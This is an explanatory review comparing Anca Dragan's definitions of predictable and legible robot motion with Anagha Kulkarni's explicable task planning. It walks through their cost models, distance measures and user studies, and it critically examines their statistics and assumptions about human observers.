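# Explicable plans and legible motion: Anagha Kulkarni's work compared with Anca Dragan's

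## What makes a robot's motion predictable or legible?

People who work near a robot guess from its motion what it is reaching for, and they notice when it does something odd. They judge it by their own idea of how it works, which may be wrong. Some roboticists have therefore built planners that consider the watcher's judgement when choosing what the robot does. Anca Dragan, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the paths of robot arms and bodies. Starting in 2016, Anagha Kulkarni and colleagues at Arizona State University worked on whole sequences of actions, looking for *explicable* plans, which are close to the plans a person expects. Dragan's definitions of predictable and legible motion came first and are simpler.

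Both lines of work use a few common terms. The *goal* is the state the robot is trying to reach, such as a hand closed around a particular cup. A *trajectory* is a continuous path to the goal. A *cost* is a number that a planner tries to keep low, such as path length, time or risk. The *observer* is the person watching, and the *observer's model* is what that person believes about the robot's actions, costs and goals. An ordinary planner needs only the robot's own costs. A planner that accounts for the observer also needs an estimate of the observer's model, and a bad estimate can lead to behavior that the observer doesn't expect or understand.

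### Two inferences in opposite directions

A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what people expect, and legible if it makes the robot's intentions clear. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that these properties are separate and often conflict. Roboticists had previously assumed that predictable motion would also be legible.

Dragan and her colleagues defined *predictable* motion as motion that matches what an observer would expect, given the goal, and *legible* motion as motion that lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. The observer infers a trajectory from a known goal in the first case, and a goal from part of a trajectory in the second. Both inferences come from the psychology of how people interpret action. In the stock example, if you know that someone wants coffee, you expect them to pour beans into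 the grinder, and if you see them pouring the beans, you conclude that they want coffee.

A robot's most predictable motion may not be its most legible. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), the longer journal version of the work, illustrates the difference with handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly for a reader but fall back on habit in a diary, where nobody expects careful handwriting. A similar difference arises when a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together. People expect a straight reach, but for the first half of the way it could be heading for either bottle. If the target is the right-hand bottle, an arc that swings out on its far side reveals the target earlier but looks a little strange.

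Predictability and legibility don't conflict when only one goal could explain the expected motion. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) give the example of a corridor. An efficient path towards one end makes no sense as a path towards the other, so the predictable motion is also the most legible.

### From cost to probability

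To turn the definitions into something a robot can compute, Dragan and colleagues borrowed the principle of rational action, the finding that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. They wrote the observer's idea of efficiency as a cost C, which assigns a number to every trajectory ξ. This C stands for what the observer thinks the robot is minimising, whatever the robot's motors or battery might favour. The most predictable trajectory to a goal is then the one with the lowest C, and any other trajectory gets the score

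predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ)).

The exponential describes an observer who considers a slightly roundabout path possible but less likely, and a very roundabout one much less likely. Dragan's 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, derives it as the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible about an observer who expects a certain average cost.

Legibility takes more steps to compute. When the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is heading for goal G as proportional to the probability of seeing that first stretch if G were the goal, multiplied by the prior probability of G. If each trajectory from S to G has weight exp(−C), the first factor is the share of the total weight that belongs to trajectories beginning with that stretch.

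Adding up all trajectories is hopeless for an arm with many joints, so Dragan and colleagues used Laplace's method, which replaces each sum with a term that depends only on the cheapest trajectory in it. The approximation treats the cost around that cheapest trajectory as a quadratic bowl. If C really is quadratic, the bowl's shape contributes only a constant, which drops out. That leaves

P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) · P(G),

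where V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of Q with the cost of going to G directly. If the robot has already made a long detour relative to some goal, the observer should doubt that it wants that goal.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole motion:

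legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger at the start, for instance T − t for a motion of duration T, because early clues are more useful. Dragan and colleagues also subtract a penalty λC(ξ), so that the robot does not take a very long path just to be slightly clearer. The planner starts with the predictable trajectory and changes it step by step to raise the score. The resulting motion looks like exaggeration, a classic principle of Disney animation, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate.

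### An example with two goals

Suppose a robot starts at (0,0). Its true goal is at (3,4) and another possible goal is at (−3,4), so each is 5 units from the start. C is path length, and the observer initially thinks both goals are equally likely.

Suppose the robot moves one unit straight towards its true goal, to (0.6, 0.8). It has 4 units left, so there is no detour, and the true goal gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. The other goal is now about 4.82 units away. Reaching it by this route would take about 5.82 units instead of 5, so its weight is exp(−0.82), or about 0.44. The probability of the true goal is therefore 1/1.44, or about 0.69.

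Now suppose the robot first moves one unit sideways, to (1,0). The true goal is then 4.47 units away, so the detour is 0.47 and the weight is 0.62. The other goal is 5.66 units away, so its detour is 1.66 and its weight is 0.19. The true goal's probability is about 0.77. The sidestep is inefficient for both goals but more so for the wrong one, so the observer can infer that the true goal is more likely. The path is now about 5.47 units long instead of 5, which lowers the predictability score by nearly 40%.

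These numbers illustrate the formula but are not exact probabilities, because path length is not quadratic. They also depend on the scale of C. If every cost is doubled, the straight first step already gives 0.84. The scale reflects how finely we assume the observer can tell efficient from inefficient motion. Goyal and colleagues use it this way to represent pedestrians who are looking at their phones.

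### The experiment of 2013

Dragan and colleagues tested whether real observers would see the conflict. They recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and showed them videos of three characters: a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot named HERB, and a human actor whose head was cropped out so that his gaze wouldn't reveal his goal. Each character reached for one of two objects that were close together, following either a trajectory that scored higher on predictability or one that scored higher on legibility.

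Separate groups judged predictability and legibility. For predictability, people learned the goal, imagined and drew the motion they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the motion matched their expectation. For legibility, people watched without knowing the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. Wrong guesses scored zero, and correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came.

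Both main results matched the theory's predictions. Viewers rated the predictable trajectories as closer to what they had expected, with F(1,310) = 21.88 and p < .001 (p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the trajectories were equivalent, and researchers usually want it below .05). On the guessing task, the legible trajectories scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, p = .019, where random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Both effects were statistically significant but small. Dragan and Srinivasa reported a 0.8-point difference in ratings, and in both tests the choice of trajectory accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

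The results are less tidy when broken down by character. For the dot, the predictable trajectory won on predictability (adjusted p < .001). For the human actor, the 2013 paper reports an adjusted p of 0.28 and counts the result as support, which a p that high does not provide. The 2014 journal version and the thesis repeat the figure, but it may well be a slip for 0.028. Another paper, *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), reports a difference as significant with t(57) = 2.43 and p = 0.45, although that t value corresponds to a p of about .02 before any correction for multiple comparisons. A zero is almost certainly missing there, and the journal version reprints that error too. Without the raw data, nobody can be sure whether 0.28 is also an error. If it is correct, the predictability half of the hypothesis held only for the dot.

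HERB was a plain failure on that half. People found its legible trajectory at least as close to their expectations as its predictable one, and their drawings were split between straight lines and curves much like the legible path. So the researchers asked five people without technical training how they thought HERB would reach, and why. They got five different answers:

- One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and so would come in from the right.
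- Another also expected an approach from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a person.
- A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments.
- A fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above.
- The fifth thought it would push against the other object to steady its grasp.

Five people is a tiny sample, but it is enough to show that the planner was wrong to use a single C for everyone. These observers had at least five ideas of what an efficient reach would be for that body. The definition of predictability still holds, but Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the particular person watching. HERB's legible trajectory still helped people guess the goal, probably because that task depends less on having the right C. A swing to the right is poor evidence for the left-hand object on almost any view of how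 HERB moves.

Expectations can also shift with experience. In a second follow-up that Dragan describes, 16 people online first saw HERB move predictably in a different situation. About 70% then picked the predictable trajectory as the better match (p = .0251). Each person probably chose twice, because 22 out of 32 choices gives exactly that p value, whereas 11 out of 16 gives roughly .1. Two choices by one person are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

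### How much exaggeration is too much

In the two-goal example, suppose the robot keeps going sideways. At (3,0), the formula gives the true goal a probability of 0.96, and the whole path is 7 units long. At (10,0), the probability is 0.996 and the path is about 18 units long. The robot is now far past its target, and a real observer would wonder whether it had broken down. The formula can't represent that doubt because it divides all the probability between the two goals, so even a bizarre path counts as evidence for whichever goal explains it better.

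Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, for a quadratic cost and two goals, bending the path further can always improve the score, so a planner that simply maximises the score becomes arbitrarily unpredictable. They therefore set a ceiling on cost, C ≤ β, and called the area within it a *trust region* because they were willing to trust their model of the observer there. In the example, a ceiling of 6 would allow the sidestep to (1,0) and forbid the one to (3,0). The ceiling is a patch, as they acknowledged, and does not change the model of the observer. A different fix is to model an observer who allows for goals that are not on the list.

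To choose the ceiling β, the researchers showed people a dot moving along one of seven trajectories, the predictable one or one of six with β doubling from 10 to 320. Of 320 recruits, 297 gave usable answers. Legibility rose with β at first and was highest on average at β = 40. Every trajectory with a β of 20 or more was more legible than the predictable one. The researchers had expected legibility to drop above some value of β, but it did not drop significantly. At β = 320, however, people tended either to guess at the very beginning or to wait until the end, which suggested a problem in the middle of the trajectory.

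So they ran a follow-up with 90 people, who answered after seeing only the first half of the motion. Confidence was higher at β = 40 than at 320, though the p-value for this comparison is misprinted. The clearer result was that people believed far more strongly at 320 than at 40 that the dot was heading for neither goal (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001). Some unpredictability helps, but a lot of it makes people drop the assumption that the dot is heading for one of the goals, which the calculation depends on. The value of 40 is specific to this scene and cost function, and would have to be found again for any other.

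### Working beside a legible robot

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot in person rather than watch videos of one. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person collected the ingredients that went with that colour, so it helped to know early which cup the robot would fetch. Everyone worked with legible, predictable and functional motion, where functional meant only that the arm reached the cup without hitting anything. The comparison put functional motion at a disadvantage, because the researchers generated several such paths and picked the least legible.

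On the order where the cups stood close together, people took 33% less time to identify the right cup with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. Where the cups stood well apart, there was no difference. Total task time was shorter with legible motion for 15 people, but the average difference was not significant (p = .27). One reason, seen in the videos, was that some people worked out the cup early and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to check that they were right.

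Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible robot. Participants also tended to rate the collaboration higher with legible than with predictable motion, especially on fluency, but the difference was not significant, and they rated the two equally on safety. The gap between functional motion and the other two was much larger. Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as the one they would have expected, even though Dragan and colleagues had used predictable motion in the practice round. The researchers explain that people rationalise, so a motion that makes the work easier comes to seem natural. As evidence they cite an online test in which people did not have to infer a goal and did pick the predictable motion. This test has the same number of participants (16), the same 70% figure and the same p value as the HERB follow-up in the thesis, so the two are evidently one study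 used twice. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that asking people after a shared task whether a robot moved as expected may mostly measure whether it was easy to work with.

In the tea task, the cup was also the obvious thing for the robot to reveal, but it is less obvious what a robot should reveal in a hallway. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk towards an oncoming robot, and people walked more smoothly when the robot's motion showed which side it would pass on than when it showed its destination.

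Newer planners learn legible motion from example trajectories. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a generator whose motion can be adjusted from ambiguous through predictable to highly legible, though they tested it only on simulated reaching, without human observers. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, built a system that automatically exaggerates its motion when another goal is close enough to cause confusion and otherwise takes the efficient path.

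## How does Kulkarni's planner make a robot's plan explicable?

A robot arm needs only a path to reach for a cup, but to deliver the cup, a robot must also decide what to do and in what order, such as whether to fetch a tray first. Choosing a sequence of separate actions is called *task planning*, and the sequence is a *plan*.

The planner works with a list of facts that are either true or false, such as "the cup is on the tray". A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Every action has preconditions (facts that must be true before the robot can act), effects (facts that the action makes true or false) and a cost. To pick up a cup, the robot must be beside it and have a free hand. Afterwards it is holding the cup and its hand is no longer free. In the notation of *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), action a is possible in state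 s if pre(a) ⊆ s. The next state is (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a), which drops the facts the action makes false and adds those it makes true. The cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs, and an ordinary planner looks for the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal.

These facts, actions and costs make up the robot's model. In the observer's model, the same action may have different preconditions, effects or costs. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a grid where some cells have a glass floor. The robot has trouble crossing glass, so its lowest-cost plan is a six-move detour. An observer who doesn't know this expects a four-move plan, and the detour looks pointless.

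### Learning how people label actions

In the first work on explicable plans, *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, including Kulkarni, did not write down the observer's model. They argued that this model is hidden and may be nothing like the robot's own. In their example, a robot has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has difficulty moving around, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort. People who don't know about the difficulty would be baffled.

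Zhang and colleagues could not inspect the observer's model, so they tried to predict people's reactions directly. They assumed that people understand a robot by linking each of its actions to a task. Suppose a rover has to collect boxes, store them and make observations. If it drives to a box and loads it, an observer can label both actions "collect". If it then drives off and comes straight back, the observer may have no label for the return trip, which then counts as inexplicable. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get a label. The researchers trained a conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, on labelled plans. The planner then used the predicted labels, together with cost, to guide its search.

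Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated rover, with a program supplying the labels in place of people. They reported that the clearer plans were about 10% longer, but their step counts show increases of 0.4% to 12% over six trials, with an average closer to 7%. In these trials the planner favored plans that made the rover's next task easier for an observer to name, which also raised explicability.

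A second test used a real robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked the same, but heavy ones took the robot more effort to lift, so its least-effort plan sometimes included extra steps to avoid lifting one. Thirteen people watched videos of plans for eight towers and labelled the actions. Explicability averaged 0.98 for the new planner and 0.78 for the least-effort plans (p < .001). People also rated the new plans easier to understand, giving them 9.65 out of 10, compared with 6.92 for the least-effort plans. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose towers for which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd.

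Another objection to the labelling method is that people can see the purpose of an action without having expected it. If a robot makes one cup of coffee by first washing every cup in the kitchen, each wash has an obvious purpose, but few people would have expected the plan. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) raised this objection in *Explicability?*, a survey of the field.

### Writing out the observer's model

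Kulkarni and colleagues took a different approach. They assumed that the robot already has the observer's model, written out with preconditions, effects and costs just like its own. The planner can then work out which plan the observer expects and measure how far any other plan departs from it. Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, a short conference version of the work, define an explicable plan as

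π* = argmin [c(π) + δ(π, π_H)].

Here π is any plan that achieves the goal in the robot's own model, c(π) is its cost in that model, π_H is the plan the observer expects, and δ is a penalty for the difference between π and π_H. The observer knows the starting state and the goal, as in Dragan's definition of predictability, but may be wrong about the robot's actions.

Even if the robot has the observer's model, it can't rely on that model alone to plan, because the expected plan may be impossible for the robot or far too inefficient. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore call the observer's model "a guide, and not an oracle". Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant where customers expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, but it can only go around them, so no planner can meet that expectation. They suggest putting up barriers so that customers expect the longer route too, which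 could be worth the expense if the robot makes the same trip every day.

The planner assumes that the robot has the observer's model, which is a big assumption. Sreedharan and colleagues defend it for homes and factories, where people often agree on how to do a job and a designer can write those norms down. It is harder to defend for a robot that does unfamiliar work among strangers.

### Three distances between plans

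The planner treats the optimal plans in the observer's model as the expected ones. There may be several, and Kulkarni and colleagues treat them all as equally explicable, so the planner compares each candidate plan with the closest of them. The observer may have had a different plan in mind, and Sreedharan and colleagues accept that the closest plan is only a stand-in for it.

Closeness depends on three distances, each running from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different:

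- The *action distance* compares the sets of actions in the two plans. It is δ_A = 1 − |A ∩ A_H| / |A ∪ A_H|, or one minus the share of all the actions that appear in both.
- The *causal link distance* applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link joins two consecutive actions if the earlier one makes a fact true that the later one needs, as when unlocking a door makes it possible to open it.
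- The *state sequence distance* compares the plans state by state. The distance d between two states is one minus the share of their facts that appear in both. If the longer plan has n states and the shorter one n′, then δ_S = (1/n) · [Σ d(s_k, s′_k) + n − n′], where the sum runs over the first n′ states. Each leftover state counts as completely different.

For the glass-floor detour, the distances are 4/7, 6/7 and 4/5.

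The action distance is not enough because it ignores the order of actions. In the car simulation that Kulkarni and colleagues built, a car changes lanes in three small sideways moves. Suppose the observer expects the car to signal before these moves, but it plans to signal after them. Both plans contain the same four actions, so the action distance is 0, although signalling after a lane change is useless to other drivers.

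The states differ much more. If a state records only the car's position and whether its signal is on, the comparison looks like this:

| After action | Expected plan | Robot's plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old lane, signal on | one move across, signal off | 1 |
| 2 | one move across, signal on | two moves across, signal off | 1 |
| 3 | two moves across, signal on | new lane, signal off | 1 |
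| 4 | new lane, signal on | new lane, signal on | 0 |

Three of the four states share nothing, so the state sequence distance is 0.75. The causal link distance depends on what the observer thinks signalling is for. If the signal is a precondition for moving sideways in the observer's model, the expected plan has three causal links, one from the signal to the first move and two between the moves. The robot's plan has only the two links between the moves, so the distance is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

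### From distances to people's scores

To learn how much each of the three distances matters to people, Kulkarni and colleagues asked participants to score each action in a plan 1 if it seemed explicable and 0 if it didn't. A plan's score is the average of its action scores. The researchers then fitted a regression, a function that predicts a plan's score from the three distances. They named this function the *explicability distance*, which is confusing because a higher value means a more explicable plan.

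Because the score is an average, it depends on the share of actions that surprised people, not on how alarming each one was. A robot that performs nine ordinary actions and then takes an unnecessary step to the left scores 0.9, and so does one that breaks a light bulb instead.

In the 2016 version of the work, the researchers first fitted the function as a weighted sum of the three distances, but it was only 28% accurate. The weight on the action distance also had the wrong sign, which would mean that using different actions made a plan more explicable. They got a far better fit with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can represent nonlinear relationships.

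### Why the search continues after its first solution

The score of an unfinished plan can go up or down with every new action. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense, so the score after them is 1, but it drops to 2/3 when the car switches on the indicator. The score of a plan that begins with a strange action can likewise rise as sensible actions follow. So if a planner always extends the partial plan with the best score and stops when it reaches the goal, it may miss a better plan that started badly.

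Kulkarni and colleagues added a method called *reconciliation search* to the Fast Downward planner. The user sets a maximum plan cost. The search repeatedly takes the partial plan with the highest predicted explicability score, extends it by every action possible in the robot's own model, and discards any extension that exceeds the maximum. It scores a partial plan by comparing it with one that leads to the same state in the observer's model. When the search reaches the goal, it stores the plan and keeps looking for better ones until no partial plans remain. The user can stop it early and take the best plan found so far.

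This procedure doesn't quite match the definition of an explicable plan. The definition adds cost and distance together, so a small gain in explicability would not justify a large cost. The search only requires the cost to stay below a limit, and it can choose any plan below that limit if the predicted score is high enough. Dragan and Srinivasa also used a limit, but theirs applied to the cost as the observer sees it, whereas this one applies to the robot's own cost. For the car tests in the 2016 version, Kulkarni and colleagues set the limit high to include the most explicable plans. The extra costs they measured are therefore roughly those of the most explicable plans the planner could find, and a planner that minimised the sum might choose plans with lower costs.

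### The car and the delivery robot

The first study used the simulated car. The researchers wrote bad driving habits into the robot's own model, including changing lanes without a signal, overtaking on the wrong side and driving slowly in the passing lane. An ordinary planner could therefore produce plans that most drivers would object to. Twenty people with driving experience rated 40 plans, which gave 159 samples for the regression. The random forest accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores (R-squared = 0.90).

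That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random forest can fit its training data very closely and Kulkarni and colleagues report no check on held-out ratings. The results on new problems are better evidence. Ten people rated the lowest-cost plan and the explicable plan from reconciliation search for each of 13 test problems, and the explicable plan scored higher every time. If the two kinds of plan were equally good, that would happen about once in 8,000 tries. The explicable plan had a higher cost in seven of the problems. In the other six, it was one of several plans tied for the lowest cost, and an ordinary planner does not choose among tied plans by how easy they are for people to follow.

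The second study used a physical robot that carried parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. The most efficient plan was to take a device and a drink together, which risked spilling the drink on the device. The explicable plan was to make separate trips. The regression had an R-squared of 0.75. Nine people rated plans for eight test problems and again gave higher scores to the explicable plans. The explicable plan was less efficient than the robot's most efficient plan in all the problems, compared with about half in the first study. Neither study therefore gives a general estimate of the efficiency lost to explicability, because the loss depends on how often the robot's most efficient plan is one that people would accept.

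These studies are small, with nine or ten raters per test and two tasks that the researchers designed themselves. The observer's model is also a weakness. For the car, Kulkarni and colleagues built it from the majority answers to a questionnaire and dropped the questions on which people were divided. The resulting model is consistent, but it leaves out cases in which drivers' expectations differ. In the 2016 version, the model agreed with only 72.3% of the labels that people gave to the car's actions. The researchers considered this a good approximation, although the labels came from the same people who had filled in the questionnaire.

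In Dragan's earlier HERB experiment, five people had five different expectations for a single reach, and whole plans leave more room for disagreement. Chakraborti and colleagues doubted that models learned from a crowd would be much use with individuals. Later work suggests some ways to handle these differences. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) replaces the full model with a simple record of which action a person expects after another, and the record can differ from user to user. The robot then explains itself when it is about to do something unexpected. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) keeps a full model but lets it change, on the assumption that people revise their beliefs about a robot as they watch it.

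### Did the raters report expectations or preferences?

A person who marks an action as inexplicable may mean "I didn't expect that" or "I don't want that". Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot. Someone may not want it to clean while they are asleep, or may not expect anyone to have designed a robot that cleans at night. Their survey, with Kulkarni as second author, calls the experiments of both Zhang and Kulkarni "noticeably susceptible" to this confusion. A hint of it appears in the 2016 version of Kulkarni's work, which describes the observer's model of the car as coming from people's "elicited preferences".

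People who gave a low score to the delivery robot's plan with the drink and the device on one tray may not have been surprised by it. They may just have disliked the idea of coffee on a laptop. Expectation and preference are even harder to separate in the car example, because most drivers both expect other cars to signal and want them to.

Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the distinction between expectations and preferences may not matter to the algorithm, which can work with either kind of score, but it does affect what the robot does. Someone might expect a cheap vacuum cleaner to bump into the furniture and still prefer that it didn't. A planner that had learned expectations would steer it into the chair legs, while one that had learned preferences would steer it around them. The studies cannot show whether the regression learned expectations or preferences. In 2013, Dragan and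 colleagues partly guarded against this problem by having people draw the motion they expected before seeing the robot's. A similar test for plans would ask people to write down the steps they expect before they see any plans.

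## Is explicability the same thing as predictability or legibility?

Explicability is close to what Dragan called predictability and quite different from legibility. A predictable motion and an explicable plan both match what an observer expects once the observer knows the goal. The main differences are that predictability concerns motion while explicability concerns tasks, and that Kulkarni's planner uses a much fuller model of the observer. The comparison is harder because researchers have used "predictability" in several senses, and in one of them a plan can be predictable without being explicable.

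### What the observer knows

Chakraborti and colleagues' survey separates the three terms by what the observer is unsure about. Explicability is how close a plan comes to the observer's expectations, given a known goal. Predictability, in the survey's sense, narrows down the plans the robot might be following, also given a known goal. Legibility narrows down the goals it might have. If you have just asked a robot for coffee, you don't need legible behavior to know its goal, but the way it makes the coffee can still surprise you.

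The "known" goal is only the one the observer has in mind. A robot's plan could be explicable even if the robot is really on its way to recharge and delivers the coffee in passing.

If the observer understood the robot perfectly, the robot's optimal plan would be one the observer expects, and a planner could not make its behavior more explicable. But a straight reach towards one of two neighboring bottles would still be just as ambiguous. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore suspect that people will need explicable behavior less as they get used to a robot's quirks, while legible and predictable behavior will stay useful for coordination.

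### Motion and tasks

Zhang and colleagues argued for treating tasks separately from motion because two different task plans can produce exactly the same motions, and people may judge the plans very differently. For example, a robot that empties a pot into the sink moves the same way whether the pot holds dishwater or soup for dinner, so a planner that considers only motion can't distinguish the two plans.

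The line between motion and tasks is blurry. Kulkarni and colleagues introduce explicable planning with an example about motion, in which a car changes lanes in sharp, precise moves because it senses and steers better than a person. A passenger may find this reckless. But their planner treats a lane change as three separate sideways steps, so it couldn't distinguish a sharp swerve from a gentle one unless someone defined them as different actions.

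Persiani and Hellström define legibility for ordinary task plans too, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), though the work is apparently several years older than its date. For each possible goal, they divide the lowest cost of any plan by the lowest cost of a plan that includes the actions seen so far. If a goal normally costs 10 and the observed actions raise that to 20, the goal scores 0.5 and the observer should doubt it. This is much like Dragan's test for detours, but it uses a ratio instead of a difference.

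### A cost function or a full model

Dragan's planner needs only one cost function, C, for both of the observer's inferences. Kulkarni's planner has full models of the observer and the robot, which may contradict each other.

Kulkarni and colleagues describe Dragan's predictability as explicability applied to motion. They consider motion the easier case because people share a simple, fixed idea of how things should move, such as in straight lines where possible. People have no such widely shared idea of how tasks should be done, so a task planner needs a fuller model of what they expect. Chakraborti and colleagues also consider it reasonable for a motion planner to assume that people expect short paths.

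Kulkarni and colleagues are right about the definitions, which match almost word for word, but their claim about people's expectations is too optimistic. It may hold for a robot crossing an open floor, but it does not hold for HERB's arm, where five people each expected a different motion for the same reach.

A larger experiment also counts against it. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), asked 25 people online to imagine how HERB would reach for a bottle, then showed them three recorded reaches and asked which one matched. One of the three came from HERB's usual planner, which looks for short paths that avoid obstacles. People picked it 62% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. After watching HERB reach for bottles in 13 positions, they picked it 77% of the time. People clearly have some shared expectations of how an arm will move, but assuming they expected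 the shortest path would have been wrong for more than a third of their answers before training.

Chakraborti and colleagues concede in a footnote that complex arms might still require a model of what the observer expects. In their journal paper, Dragan and Srinivasa call finding the right C for each observer "a key challenge". So for arms, Dragan's method has the same problem as Kulkarni's, because both require finding out what the particular observer expects.

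### One word with several meanings

Kulkarni and her co-authors have not always matched Dragan's terms to their own in the same way. Zhang and colleagues compared Dragan's *legibility* to their own *predictability*, which is how easily an observer can tell which task comes next. Each action gets one label for explicability and another for the task the observer expects next, and the predictability score is roughly the share of actions whose second label is right. This resembles legibility because the observer infers the robot's next aim from what it has done so far. But Zhang's observer already knows the overall goal, which legible motion is supposed to reveal.

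The survey lists Dragan's 2013 work under "predictability", which it defines as leaving few possible plans, but her definition seems closer to the survey's definition of explicability.

A small version of the survey's grid example shows how explicability and predictability differ. Suppose the robot's goal is two cells to the right and one cell up. There are three shortest routes: right-right-up, right-up-right and up-right-right. All three are explicable, because each is as short as the observer could expect. If the robot first moves right, two routes are still possible, but if it first moves up, only one is. Only up-right-right is therefore predictable after one step.

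A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. In another of the survey's grids, the observer expects the robot to go straight to the goal, but the robot takes a different route because its protruding arm could hit the wall. The observer doesn't know about the arm, so the route seems odd. Once the robot has set off, though, there is only one way for it to continue, so the observer can predict the rest of the plan.

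This can happen only after the robot has started to move. If an observer can foresee the whole plan before the first step, it must be one of the plans they expect.

### Guessing the rest of a plan

Dragan later worked on task planning herself, at the University of California, Berkeley. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, with Dragan as the last author, call a plan *t-predictable* if an observer who knows the goal can foresee the rest of it after seeing the first t actions. The score for a plan with actions a₁ to a_T, starting state S and goal G is

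P_t = P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, a_t).

If t is 0, this becomes Dragan's original predictability. As in her earlier work, a plan with cost c gets an exponential weight, here exp(−βc), where a higher β means the observer expects the robot to stick more closely to the lowest-cost plan. The score is the weight of the robot's remaining actions divided by the total weight of every way to finish from that point. The cost of the first t actions cancels out, so the planner can start inefficiently if that makes the rest obvious.

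For example, suppose a robot has to visit five targets. Its shortest route starts at target 5, which makes 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of 1, 2 and 3 unclear. If it starts at target 1 instead, people can easily guess that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

A legible robot reveals a goal that is already fixed, whereas a t-predictable planner chooses both the beginning of the plan and the ending that the beginning reveals. Fisac and colleagues give the example of cooking with a robot that picks up a knife. Legible behavior helps you see that it is about to slice vegetables, and t-predictable behavior helps you see the order in which it will slice them.

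They also distinguish their measure from explicability, which they take to measure only whether there is some way to complete the plan and reach the goal. This describes Zhang's labelling method, which they cite, more accurately than it describes Kulkarni's distances, which depend on the particular plans the observer expects.

Fisac and colleagues tested their planner online with 200 people, after excluding 42 who failed attention checks. Participants saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets, then predicted the order in which it would visit the rest. The robots used plans optimised to be predictable after t = 0, 1 or 2 targets. People predicted best when t matched the number of targets they had seen, although after two targets the 2-predictable robot's advantage over the 1-predictable one was not significant. The model's predicted success rates correlated with people's actual rates (r =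 0.87). The researchers chose layouts where t-predictability should help a lot, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary layouts.

After seeing two targets, people tended to predict the 2-predictable robot better than the 1-predictable one, but they did not prefer it. Its first two moves confused and frustrated them, and one person complained of its "weird starting points". These inexplicable first moves made the rest of the plan predictable. Fisac and colleagues suggest combining several values of t. If the mix included t = 0, the planner would also favor plans that people expect from the start, which is the purpose of explicability.

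They then had 14 people work with a robot in person. Each participant had to steer a small toy robot to the larger robot's third, fourth and fifth stops before the larger robot got there. Participants succeeded more often when the larger robot was 1-predictable than when it took the shortest route (p < .001), and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the 1-predictable robot.

### When the observer can't make sense of the robot

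Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, tried to define explicability, predictability and legibility for the same observer. The older definitions made this difficult because they rested on different assumptions:

| Measure | Models of the robot that the observer considers | Is the robot's own model one of them? |
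|---|---|---|
| Explicability | one | not necessarily |
| Predictability | one | yes |
| Legibility | several, with different goals | yes |

In the older work on legibility, the observer also never considers that the robot might be doing something they haven't thought of. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore added an "unknown" model, which gives every possible behavior the same small probability, as if the robot were acting at random. The observer initially gives this model a low probability and raises it when the robot does something that none of the other models can explain.

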